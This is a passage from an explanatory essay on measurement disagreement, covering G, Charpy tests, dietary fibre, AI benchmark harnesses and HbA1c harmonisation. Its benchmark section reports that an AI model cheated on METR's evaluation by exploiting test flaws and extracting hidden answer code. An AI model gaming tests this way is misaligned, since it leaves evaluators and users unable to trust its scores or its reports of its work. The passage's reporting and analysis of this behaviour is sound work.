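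Researchers have since found some of the missing errors. A Chinese group published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999, then raised it to 6.6723 ± 0.0009 after correcting for the air that its masses displaced and for their uneven density. The change was more than three times the original uncertainty. Another team had applied a density correction twice.

For G, CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the physical constants, takes a weighted mean and multiplies the stated uncertainties by 3.9. It chooses the multiplier so that no result lies more than two enlarged uncertainties from the mean. One result, from the BIPM in France, determines the multiplier because it lies 7.8 stated uncertainties from the mean, further than any other. Merkatas and colleagues object that sixteen perfectly consistent results would have a 53 per cent chance of including at least one more than two uncertainties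 from the mean. The objection matters little for G, since 3.9 is close to the Birge ratio.

The choice of model matters more, as the calculations by Merkatas and colleagues show:

| Method | G | Standard uncertainty | s_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, errors × 3.9 | 6.67429 | 0.00015 | none |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 6.67399 | 0.00025 | 0.00056 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | 6.67389 | 0.00026 | 0.00095 |
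| Bayesian random effects | 6.67389 | 0.00027 | 0.00095 |
| Mixture with two levels of dark uncertainty | 6.67408 | 0.00024 | 0.0004 and 0.0011 |

Restricted maximum likelihood also estimates s_L, by choosing the value that makes the data most probable. The table leaves out their Mandel-Paule estimate of 0.00235 because it seems to be wrong. It is more than twice the standard deviation of the sixteen values, and solving the Mandel-Paule equation for their data gives about 0.00096, in line with the other methods.

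The random-effects values are lower because they weight the results more evenly. Two results from 2018, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.000078, carry 47 per cent of the weight in a mean calculated CODATA's way, but only about 15 per cent in a random-effects mean with s_L = 0.00095. Several low results with large uncertainties barely affect the CODATA mean but pull the random-effects mean down.

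Merkatas and colleagues also dislike adding the same dark uncertainty to every result, because this penalises values near the middle as heavily as values far out. Their mixture model allows two levels of dark uncertainty and estimates how likely each result is to belong to each level. It predicted held-out results slightly better than a model with one level, but the difference was well within its uncertainty. The mixture model also favours results that agree with the majority, which would be a mistake if the majority shared an error.

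In the preprint *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, Kumar (2026) found that multiplying the stated errors fit the sixteen values better than adding a fixed amount to them, with about six times the relative weight on a standard criterion. This is moderate evidence for Birge's assumption in this one data set, but Kumar does not claim that the laboratories' actual errors are proportional to their stated ones.

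### The 2026 measurement

*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) had no new result to add for its 2022 adjustment, which, according to Kumar, kept the factor of 3.9. In April 2026, NIST announced a new value from a ten-year attempt to repeat the BIPM experiment. The team used BIPM's torsion balance, which measures how far a thin metal strip twists when heavy masses attract lighter ones. To keep the analysis blind, a colleague had altered the recorded weights of some of the masses by a secret amount.

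The new value is 6.67387, which is 0.0235 per cent below the BIPM value. That gap is about ten times the uncertainty BIPM stated, although the apparatus was largely the same.

The new value is also 0.00042 below the Birge-type mean, nearly three times that mean's enlarged uncertainty, and almost equal to the random-effects value of 6.67389. This match is only weak evidence for the random-effects model, because with an s_L of 0.00095, a new experiment could easily have landed 0.001 away on either side.

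Kumar compared the NIST data with the earlier results, leaving out the BIPM result to avoid counting the same apparatus on both sides. With all errors as stated, the new data were very unlikely. When he multiplied the old uncertainties and NIST's by 2.97, the factor needed to reconcile the old results, the probability rose to 0.38. When he enlarged only the uncertainty of the historical mean, it was about 2 in 10 million. So the new measurement agrees with the earlier results only if one assumes that NIST understated its errors about as much as its predecessors did.

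There is some sign that it did. NIST measured G with copper and with sapphire masses, and in two ways: letting the balance turn freely, or holding it still with a voltage. NIST's announcement describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but the four values that Kumar takes from the scientific paper are not:

| Masses | Balance held still | Balance free to turn |
|---|---|---|
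| Copper | 6.67364 | 6.67402 |
| Sapphire | 6.67264 | 6.67364 |

Their χ² is 25 where 3 would be normal, which gives a Birge ratio of 2.9 inside a single experiment.

Kumar may have found part of the cause. In every configuration the free balance recorded about 1.9 piconewton metres more torque, or twisting force, than the held one. The gravitational torque on the sapphire masses was less than half that on the copper ones, so a fixed offset shifts G by about 60 parts per million for copper and 140 for sapphire. A fixed offset fits the four differences well (χ² of 1.1), far better than a fixed percentage does (12.1). The analysis rests on four points and does not show which mode is wrong. But if the offset is real, physicists can look for its cause and correct it, which is better than enlarging error bars.

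### The NIST Consensus Builder

The *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) describes NIST's free web application for combining results like these. The user enters each laboratory's value and standard uncertainty and, if known, the degrees of freedom behind that uncertainty, a measure of how much data supports it. The application returns a consensus value, its uncertainty and, on request, each laboratory's degree of equivalence.

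The NIST Consensus Builder offers three methods. Koepke and colleagues recommend DerSimonian-Laird mainly for ten or more results, because it estimates s_L, the between-laboratory standard deviation, poorly with fewer. For smaller groups they suggest the Bayesian method, but warn that the user's starting assumptions about s_L will then influence the answer.

The remaining method, the linear pool, picks a laboratory at random, draws a value from the normal distribution defined by that laboratory's result and uncertainty, and repeats this many times. The spread of all the draws is the uncertainty. For the cereal with equal uncertainties, it is 0.48, twice the random-effects figure. It does not shrink as more laboratories join, because it describes where a randomly chosen laboratory's answer would lie, not how precisely the group has estimated the average.

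The manual's main example is a key comparison in which six institutes measured a banned industrial chemical, PCB 28, in sediment. The results ranged from 31.9 to 35.8 nanograms per gram, and their standard deviation was nearly three times the typical stated uncertainty. All three methods gave a consensus of 33.6, with uncertainties of 0.77 for DerSimonian-Laird, 0.79 for the Bayesian method and 1.55 for the linear pool.

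Koepke and colleagues call it "statistical malpractice" to try all three and keep the result one likes best. This is tempting because the result depends on the method. In a comparison by Merkatas and colleagues, estimates of G from different methods varied by 78 per cent of the typical stated uncertainty of one estimate.

The manual also advises against dropping a result just because it lies far from the others. Doing so would make the dark uncertainty look too small, as *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment* (2024) points out for tests of filter materials.

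### When there should be no average

A random-effects mean is meaningful only if the laboratories' biases scatter around zero. Its enlarged error bar may not cover a bias that the laboratories share, because the enlargement depends on how much their results disagree, and a shared bias doesn't make them disagree. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a study of measurements for semiconductor manufacturing, therefore treats its estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound.

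An average is also meaningless if the laboratories have measured different quantities, according to Koepke and colleagues, who distinguish such persistent differences from random biases around one value. Physicists assume that G is the same everywhere, and NIST considers an overlooked experimental error the most likely reason for the conflicting values, so averaging them makes sense. But the five numbers for the cereal don't show whether the laboratories disagree about the same kind of sugar content or some counted only added sugar.

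National institutes faced this decision after comparing how they realised the freezing point of silver. The comparison gave twelve differences, each between the temperature one laboratory measured and the temperature the organising laboratory measured on a circulating master cell. The institutes could not agree on whether to calculate a reference value, so they voted. The majority wanted one, although the final report stated that it had "no physical meaning" and only provided a common baseline.

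NIST objected that the cells used to compare the laboratories were not all identical, so converting the results to a common basis introduced correlations between the errors that the usual formulas ignored. Canada's National Research Council objected that which laboratories failed depended on the method used to calculate the reference value. The council pooled the twelve results, found two separate peaks and concluded that a consensus value between them would be meaningless.

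In that case, publishing the individual results and the differences between pairs of laboratories seems better than publishing an average, which could suggest an agreement that the laboratories have not reached. Anyone who needs a baseline can still calculate one. The kilogram is different because calibrations depend on one shared value.

### What five laboratories cannot show

The random-effects calculation for the cereal assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Five results are too few to confirm this, because they would fit equally well if four laboratories did decent work and one made a blunder, or if biases are usually small and occasionally very large.

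The best estimate depends on which of these is true. If the biases are normally distributed, it is the mean, 10.0. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it is the median, 10.1. If E blundered, it is the mean of the other four, 10.2. Those four still have a χ² of 11.6, above the limit of 7.8, so removing E does not remove the dark uncertainty.

Rare faults are the hardest to detect. If one laboratory in ten has a serious fault, a group of five has a 59 per cent chance of including none with a fault. The group would need to have 29 laboratories for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

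The size of the spread is also uncertain, so the usual factor of 2 for a 95 per cent interval is too small. Under the normal assumption, the right factor for five results is 2.8, which gives 9.4 to 10.6 for the mean. A sixth laboratory's result, with the same stated uncertainty, could lie anywhere from 8.4 to 11.6. A customer who plans to send the cereal to one laboratory needs this wider interval.

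## Can a result be wrong when the test defines the quantity?

Averaging laboratories' results makes sense only if they all measured the same thing, and for some quantities that requires using the same method. *Methods of analysis relating to the composition of edible caseins and caseinates*, a legal text on milk proteins, defines moisture content as the mass a sample loses when dried at 102 ± 1 °C until its mass is constant. This includes anything else that evaporates at that temperature and excludes any water that remains. A laboratory that dried the sample at 130 °C might remove more of the water and get closer to the true water content, but its moisture result would be wrong under this definition.

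Metrologists call a quantity defined by its test a method-defined measurand. CCQM (2019), the CIPM committee for chemical and biological measurement, uses ISO's definition, under which a documented and widely accepted procedure defines the quantity and only results from that procedure are comparable. ISO's examples include crude fibre in food, the impact toughness of metals, extractable lead in soil and enzyme activity. An enzyme's activity is the speed of the reaction it drives, which changes with the temperature and the chemicals present. JCTLM's *Glossary* (2023), from a committee on standards in laboratory medicine, therefore treats the procedure as an essential part of the definition.

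A Kibble balance and a silicon sphere have little in common, but both should give the same mass for the same weight. So when the Canadian and German institutes differed by 50 µg in 2021, there was a mistake to look for. But if one chemist measures all the lead in a soil sample and another measures only what a specified acid dissolves, their results will differ even if neither has made a mistake.

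### The energy that breaks a steel bar

In a Charpy test, a heavy pendulum swings down and breaks a small notched steel bar. The lower the pendulum rises afterwards, the more energy the bar absorbed. Buyers of structural steel often require a minimum absorbed energy, measured in joules (J).

Some of that energy never goes into the steel, because the striker, the part of the pendulum that hits the bar, stores some of it by flexing at the moment the bar snaps. *Influence of striker design on the absorbed energy* used a computer simulation to investigate why the strikers on one machine had failed a routine check.

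The test standards specify the dimensions of the bar and of the machine parts that touch it. According to Lucon, McCowan and Santoyo (2015), in *Certification of NIST Room Temperature Low-Energy and High-Energy Charpy Verification Specimens*, inspecting each machine's dimensions and alignment could not explain why results from different machines differed by up to 100 per cent. The US Army therefore made batches of nearly identical bars for laboratories to break on their own machines. ASTM, an American standards body, adopted the procedure in 1956, and the differences between Army contractors' results then fell to 1.4 J or 5 per cent, whichever was greater.

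NIST now runs the programme and evaluates more than 1,500 industrial machines a year. A machine passes if its average is within 1.4 J or 5 per cent of the certified value for the batch. The certified value is the average from three reference machines that NIST keeps in Boulder, Colorado.

The reference machines don't always agree either. Lucon and Splett (2018), in *Effect of Charpy Striker Configuration on Low- and High-Energy NIST Verification Specimens*, broke about 25 bars from each of four batches on each machine. The three machines' averages for one batch were 109.5, 122.5 and 108.8 J. The second machine was 7.8 per cent above the mean of the three, so it would have failed the 5 per cent rule on that batch, even though its own result is part of that mean.

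The standards also allow two shapes of striker, with an edge radius of 2 or 8 mm. Most earlier studies found that the 8 mm striker gives higher values above about 200 J and that the choice hardly matters below that. Lucon and Splett tested four batches well below 200 J and found a significant difference in two of them, with the 2 mm striker giving the higher values. They found no consistent pattern that would let NIST convert one value into the other, so NIST certifies each batch separately for each striker. A Charpy energy should therefore be reported with the striker radius.

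Several countries have their own reference machines. In McCowan, Pauwels and colleagues (2000), *International Comparison of Impact Verification Programs*, the certified values from the United States, Japan, France and the European Commission were often within 1 per cent of the study's averages. But when NIST and its French counterpart broke bars from the same batches on nominally identical machines, Lucon, McCowan and colleagues found statistically significant differences in absorbed energy, and the reasons were unclear.

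### Soluble fibre in white rice

Dietary fibre is roughly the carbohydrate that the small intestine cannot digest. The British definition of 1991 named the technique for measuring it, that of Englyst and Cummings "or other comparable techniques". SACN, the committee that advises the UK government on nutrition, reproduces the definition in its *Statement on Dietary Fibre* (2008).

Many other laboratories used methods from AOAC, an association of analytical chemists. *Re‐evaluation of celluloses* describes the older ones, in which enzymes remove the starch and protein. The chemist then filters out the insoluble fibre and adds alcohol to the remaining liquid, which makes the longer soluble carbohydrates settle out for weighing. Shorter carbohydrates stay dissolved, and the chemist discards them with the liquid. *Re‐evaluation of polydextrose (E 1200) as a food additive* explains that these include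 polydextrose, which manufacturers add to food to raise its fibre content.

A newer AOAC method also measures the carbohydrates that stay dissolved. *Validity of the Intake of Sugars, Amino Acids, and Fatty Acids*, a Japanese study of diet questionnaires, gives these values for soluble fibre, in grams per 100 grams:

| Food | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Boiled soybeans | 0.9 | 2.2 |
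| Plain bread | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| White rice | 0 | 0.9 |

One laboratory could report no soluble fibre in white rice and another 0.9 grams, and both could have done faultless work.

The choice of method affects public advice. The UK used to recommend 18 grams of fibre a day, measured by the Englyst method. SACN's *Carbohydrates and Health* raised this to 30 grams, measured by AOAC methods, and estimated that the old 18 grams would be about 23 to 24 grams by those methods. The real increase is therefore 6 or 7 grams, not 12. This conversion can only hold for a typical diet, because the gap between methods varies by food.

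The idea of fibre, unlike the definition of moisture in milk protein, came before the method. Codex, the international food standards body, agreed on a definition in 2009 after 16 years of debate (Salo, Niinistö and colleagues, 2023, *Intake and sources of dietary fibre and dietary fibre fractions*). Chemists then developed methods to match it, and McCleary and McLoughlin tested a further revision in a collaborative study (2022, *Determination of Insoluble, Soluble, and Total Dietary Fiber in Foods*). Salo and colleagues say that older methods missed some types of fibre, which makes sense only if fibre is more than what those methods measured.

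### What bias can still mean

If a method fails to extract some of the sulphur in a sample, the shortfall is an error. Extractable lead is defined as the lead that the prescribed acid removes, so any lead left behind is not an error. The method therefore cannot be biased, though a laboratory can still introduce bias when using it.

A laboratory is biased if it departs from the written procedure, for example by running the oven at 106 °C instead of 102 °C. If the procedure doesn't fully determine the result, a laboratory can follow it and still be biased compared with a reference laboratory. Charpy machines need to be checked against both the procedure and a reference, because machines with the right dimensions can still give very different energies. If the three machines in Boulder that set the American scale all drifted in the same way, the scale would drift too, and NIST would need bars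 from an older batch or another country's machines to notice.

The physicist Percy Bridgman applied this way of thinking to all scientific concepts. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. Under this view, called operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, although Bridgman allowed physicists to use one name where the results agree. He wanted to stop them from assuming that a concept still applies where nobody has measured it.

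The main objection to defining a quantity by its test, pressed by the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that every new procedure would create a new concept. Nobody could then say that a newer method measures the same thing better. A Kibble balance and a silicon sphere would measure two different kinds of mass, and a 50 µg gap between them would be no reason to look for a mistake.

Even the Charpy test doesn't quite fit Bridgman's account. In tests by Lucon, McCowan and Santoyo, two broken bars jammed in the machine and gave 23.2 and 22.4 J, while the other 28 bars in the group averaged 16.7 J. NIST discards results from jammed bars. An operationalist can count that rule as part of the procedure, but whoever wrote it wanted to know the energy needed to break steel and knew that the machine sometimes measures something else.

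### How much a benchmark score depends on the protocol

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, but the score can also depend on the harness, the software that runs the tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI examined this effect on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Changing only the harness moved the score by up to 11 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI doesn't say whether these are percentage points.

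The effect is smaller on simple tests. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the amount of randomness in one OpenAI model's answers, the model's average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

A much larger difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

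The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The runs at matching settings are a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already argued for the second kind of harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and summaries. OpenAI argued that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation. It had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same effect.

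The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the data it had collected:

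| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The intervals do not include the uncertainty about which rule is right, and the amount of cheating may depend on the prompts and task wording.

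### When two scores disagree

On one view, a score describes only how a model performed under a particular protocol. Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent then measure two different quantities, like Charpy energies from two different strikers, so they don't conflict. Their average, 81 per cent, doesn't describe any test that anyone ran. Two evaluators disagree only if they used the same protocol on the same version of the model and still got different results.

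Even when the test defines the quantity, a score can be wrong if the test wasn't run as specified. Epoch AI found that one company hosting an OpenAI model did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Anyone who published those results as three different effort levels would have departed from their own protocol, like a chemist who set the oven to the wrong temperature.

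ARC Prize similarly says that its two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but the labels are easily lost. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9 per cent was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. Astra's score on the Standard harness is 62.7 per cent.

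Most benchmark scores also don't meet metrologists' criteria for a method-defined measurand. CCQM accepts one only if, among other things, its method is internationally agreed, specifically defined and stable over time. It rejected moisture in grain because national oven methods vary widely in their procedures and results. GPQA-Diamond has a similar problem. Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running it and found that they use different prompts and that their default settings for randomness range from 0 to 1.

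When a quantity fails these tests, CCQM recommends defining it more narrowly. The usual test for protein in food, for example, measures nitrogen and multiplies it by an agreed factor, so CCQM suggests reporting the nitrogen. An evaluator could similarly report "Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness" instead of "Astra's score". The narrower result is easier to check but less useful to a company that wants to know how the model will perform in its own software.

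The other position is that the model has a capability independent of any protocol, which each protocol measures imperfectly. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent then means that at least one of the scores is badly biased. The Standard harness score is more likely to be biased, since that harness discards the model's earlier reasoning. Oddly, the model also scores higher on it with no reasoning than with a little, whereas on the Provider Adapter the effort setting hardly matters. But ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. If working from one's own notes is a separate skill, the two harnesses measure different abilities and neither score need be biased.

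METR's treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol fits the second position better. If a time horizon were only the outcome of METR's protocol, the model's would be 11.3 hours, because the usual rule counts cheating as failure. Instead, METR looked at other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, as people do when a number is supposed to estimate something else, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its best rivals.

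If two protocols measure the same capability, it should be possible to work out how their scores relate, as SACN did for fibre. But in Epoch AI's results, the harness matters more for weaker models, so no single correction would work for all models. An evaluator therefore can't simply adjust its score to match another's, though this doesn't prove that the protocols measure different capabilities.

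When two evaluators use different protocols, their scores can differ without contradicting each other, but the conclusions they draw from those scores can still conflict. If one evaluator concludes from the Standard harness that Astra cannot solve a certain game, and Astra then solves it on the Provider Adapter, that conclusion is wrong even though the score was measured correctly. A failure on the Standard harness would not refute the success on the Provider Adapter, because a model can fail in a weak set-up at something it is able to do.

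Two evaluators could watch the same run, agree on everything the model did, and still report 11 hours and more than 270 hours, because they disagree about whether cheating should count as success. More runs would not settle that disagreement. An employer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count a stolen answer as a failure, but someone worried about what the model could do to a computer system would want to know that it can steal the answer.

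## How were cholesterol and HbA1c results brought into line?

Disagreement between laboratories that use different methods can do more harm in blood tests than in measurements of the soluble fibre in white rice, because doctors compare blood results with a threshold to decide on treatment. In the United States, a total cholesterol of 240 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or more counts as high. If a patient's true value is 225, a laboratory whose results are 7 per cent too high will report 241, which is above the threshold.

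### Cholesterol

In 1946 the pathologist F. William Sunderman and colleagues surveyed how accurately laboratories across Pennsylvania made common chemical measurements. Belk and Sunderman published the results in 1947. According to *Seventy-five years of service*, a history of the College of American Pathologists' proficiency tests, the College then set up a national survey. By 1949 it was mailing samples to 650 laboratories, and about 500 sent back results.

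The cholesterol in those samples was dissolved in chloroform. In blood, most cholesterol is bound to fatty acids and packed into particles with protein, so a laboratory has to free and extract it before measuring it. Because the samples needed neither step, a laboratory that lost a fifth of its patients' cholesterol during extraction could still have done well on them. Similarly, the British radiocarbon laboratories agreed closely when they received ready-made benzene.

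Checking cholesterol results on real blood serum requires a trusted value for that serum, which the CDC obtains with the Abell-Kendall method. The chemist uses alkali to break the bond between cholesterol and fatty acids, extracts the free cholesterol with a solvent, adds chemicals that turn it green and measures the strength of the colour. *Review of methods for the determination of cellular cholesterol content* calls the original version too cumbersome for large-scale use. A reference laboratory can accept this because it only has to assign values to a few samples, which other laboratories use to check their faster methods.

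*Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing* explains that plant sterols and the substances from which the body makes cholesterol interfere with the Abell-Kendall method. The CDC now has a mass spectrometry method for total cholesterol, but its programmes for LDL and HDL cholesterol still rely on Abell-Kendall. The same article warns that this method takes so much skill that there may soon be nobody left to run it.

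The CDC runs the Lipid Standardization Program for laboratories and supports a network of reference laboratories that work with manufacturers. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* describes their main work as defining the reference methods and maintaining uniform serum materials. Participation is voluntary. In the network, a manufacturer and a reference laboratory each analyse part of the same sample, and the manufacturer adjusts its method if the results differ.

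The National Cholesterol Education Program's accuracy goals require a total error below 12 per cent for LDL and 13 per cent for HDL. Laboratories usually calculate total error as the bias plus 1.96 times the relative standard deviation of repeated results. An LDL method with a bias of 4 per cent and a relative standard deviation of 4 per cent has a total error of 11.8 per cent and just passes, but it would fail if its bias rose to 5 per cent.

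*The extended lipid panel assay* gives the results of one participant, which measures cholesterol by nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique unrelated to Abell-Kendall's colour reaction. Every quarter the CDC sent the participant three serum samples without revealing their values. In the first quarter of 2019 the participant measured total cholesterol at 166.9, 117.5 and 176.4 mg/dL, compared with the CDC's values of 169.4, 116.1 and 176.2. Its average bias over the year was below 3 per cent for total and HDL cholesterol, although its result for one HDL sample was 5.4 per cent too high.

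Unrelated methods can therefore agree closely on cholesterol, but this result doesn't measure how well the average laboratory does, because the participant volunteered and was presenting its own assay. Methods that agree on one kind of blood also may not agree on another, so Japanese researchers compared four manufacturers' LDL and HDL tests with the CDC's methods separately in healthy people and in patients.

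### HbA1c before 1993

Some of the glucose in blood attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached to the first amino acid of its beta chain. Red cells circulate for about 106 days, so the share of haemoglobin in this form reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous weeks and months, whereas a glucose test measures the level at a single moment.

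In 1993 only half of American laboratories reported HbA1c. Another 21 per cent reported HbA1, a broader group that includes other modified haemoglobins, and 29 per cent reported all haemoglobin with glucose attached anywhere. One study of seven methods found that results for a single sample ranged from 4.0 to 8.1 per cent, a range that includes today's 6.5 per cent threshold for diagnosing diabetes. English and Lenters-Westra write in *HbA1c method performance* that the relative spread between laboratories was above 20 per cent.

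The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) made this disagreement urgent. The nine-year trial ended in 1993 and showed that the risk of complications such as eye and kidney damage closely follows a patient's HbA1c. Doctors could now aim for a particular HbA1c level, but only if their laboratory's results were comparable to the trial's.

The DCCT had measured HbA1c with a Bio-Rex 70 column, which separates haemoglobins by electric charge. The method also measured other substances as HbA1c, so its results were almost 2 percentage points too high. The American Association for Clinical Chemistry still chose it as the interim reference method because all the evidence on risk was in Bio-Rex values, and doctors couldn't have looked up values from a more accurate method in the trial's results. The equipment was also still running for a follow-up study of the trial's patients.

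Chemists call this approach harmonisation. It gets different methods to agree on a common scale, whether or not the scale is right. Standardisation also requires a defined quantity, a reference method that measures it and a reference material, so that every result traces back to them. In 1993 nobody had pure HbA1c or a method specific to it, so only harmonisation was possible.

### Why laboratories could not share one calibrator

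A "universal calibrator" is blood with a known value that is sent to every laboratory so they can adjust their instruments to it. NGSP's *Background* reports that early attempts to harmonise results this way worked for some methods and failed for others. Preparing blood for storage can alter it, and only some methods react to the alteration.

A material is commutable for a pair of methods if the relation between the two methods' results is the same for the material as for patient samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, stress that commutability depends on the methods as well as the material.

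Suppose two methods both read 7.0 per cent on fresh blood from the same patient, but freeze-drying the blood lowers the second method's reading to 6.6 and leaves the first unchanged. A survey using freeze-dried blood would then make the second method appear to read 0.4 too low. A laboratory that corrected for this by adding 0.4 to its results would start telling patients 7.4 instead of 7.0. Two methods that give different results on patients' blood can also agree on the survey sample, which would hide the difference.

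The College of American Pathologists' *2003 fresh frozen human serum sample* discusses a laboratory whose result on a processed sample is 15 mg/dL away from the reference value. The laboratory can't tell how much of the difference comes from its calibration and how much from the sample, so it can't use the result to judge its calibration for patient samples. English and Lenters-Westra advise laboratories to ask the manufacturer to find the cause, and never to correct their results with a factor calculated from survey data.

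### Certifying the manufacturers

In 1996 the Association's plan became the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, now called NGSP. It copied the cholesterol network, including its split-sample comparisons. A central laboratory running the DCCT method sets the scale and monitors secondary reference laboratories, which use faster methods and work directly with manufacturers. Each manufacturer chooses calibration material to suit its own method, and the NGSP judges the results on patient blood.

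Randie Little, who coordinated the NGSP until 2025, describes the test in a talk published by the manufacturer QuidelOrtho. A manufacturer taking the test and a secondary reference laboratory both measure 40 fresh or fresh-frozen blood samples, and at least 36 of the manufacturer's results must be within 5 per cent of the laboratory's.

This is mainly a test for bias. A method whose differences from the reference laboratory have a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent passes about 97 per cent of the time if it has no bias, but about 5 per cent of the time if it has a bias of 3 per cent.

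A manufacturer takes the test under ideal conditions, at its own site, with one instrument and one batch of chemicals. The College's surveys show what happens in ordinary laboratories. In 1996 the College began a pilot survey with fresh whole blood, which avoids most of the problems of processed samples, and the NGSP's laboratories supplied the target values. Until 2007, however, the College graded each laboratory only against others using the same method. It then switched to the NGSP targets and accepted results within 15 per cent. It tightened the limit to 12 per cent in 2008, 10 in 2009, 8 in 2010, 7 in 2011 and 6 by 2013.

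| Period | Results compared | Relative spread between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1993 | All methods | over 20% |
| 2002 | Within each method, for most certified methods | under 5% |
| 2013 | All methods | over 3.5% |
| 2023 | All methods | 2.8–2.9% |
| 2025 | All methods | 2.5–2.8% |

For a patient at the diagnostic HbA1c threshold of 6.5 per cent, a spread of 20 per cent means a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, and a spread of 2.7 per cent means less than 0.2 points. According to the minutes of the NGSP (2025) steering committee, 96.9 to 98.8 per cent of results in the 2025 survey were within the 6 per cent limit.

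Some of the early improvement came from laboratories agreeing on what to report. By the end of 2002, 98 per cent of laboratories in the survey reported HbA1c or an equivalent, up from 50 per cent in 1993. There was also no comparison group, and instruments would probably have improved anyway. But better instruments alone mostly reduce scatter, and wouldn't have put methods that count different molecules on the same scale.

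### Defining the molecule

Meanwhile, the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) worked on standardisation. It produced nearly pure HbA1c and nearly pure haemoglobin without the attached glucose, and in 2002 it published a reference method that uses mixtures of the two as calibrators. The method separates the molecules by liquid chromatography and measures them by mass spectrometry or capillary electrophoresis.

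The pure calibrators aren't commutable with hospital instruments. A reference laboratory in the Netherlands therefore prepares eight pools of patient blood a year, the IFCC's network assigns their values, and manufacturers use them to set their own calibrators. The pools are frozen, which is a problem for some bedside devices. In a 2014 evaluation of seven such devices, the frozen pools were not commutable with three. The devices calibrated on frozen blood gave results too low on fresh blood.

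European law requires manufacturers to show that their tests trace back to reference methods and materials. To help them find suitable ones, the IFCC, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and an international association of accreditation bodies set up the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine. The committee reviews reference materials, methods and laboratories and lists those it accepts.

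The IFCC's method counts only true HbA1c, so its results were lower than the NGSP's, by 1.5 to 2 percentage points over most of the range. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives the master equation that links the two scales:

NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

The IFCC unit is millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin, so 10 mmol/mol is 1 per cent. A result of 53 mmol/mol becomes 0.09148 × 53 + 2.152 = 7.0 per cent. Sweden and Japan had each harmonised their laboratories to a different method, so the same blood had four values:

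| Scale | Result for the same blood |
|---|---|
| IFCC | 53 mmol/mol (5.3%) |
| Sweden | 6.1% |
| Japan | 6.6% |
| NGSP | 7.0% |

If laboratories had switched to the true percentage, a patient used to seeing 7.0 would have seen 5.3 and might have thought the diabetes was under control. The IFCC chose a different unit, mmol/mol, partly to prevent this. Since 2014 Japanese doctors have used only NGSP values, a change that English and Lenters-Westra consider a step backwards scientifically. American laboratories also report NGSP percentages. Comparisons of relative spread also have to allow for the unit, because the master equation that converts between the two adds a constant. A spread of 2.5 per cent at an NGSP value of 7.0 is equivalent to 3.6 per cent at 53 mmol/mol.

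Harmonisation seems to account for most of the agreement, since the spread within most certified methods was already below 5 per cent in the year the IFCC published its method. The IFCC added a way to detect drift. If the Bio-Rex column drifted, the whole scale would drift with it, as with the Charpy machines in Boulder, and the surveys would not reveal it. The two networks therefore exchange samples twice a year. *The IFCC reference measurement system for HbA1c*, a six-year review, reports that the NGSP scale did not drift but the Japanese scale fell by 0.03 percentage points a year. The NGSP says that its master equation has now been stable for more than 20 years.

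### Why it worked for HbA1c

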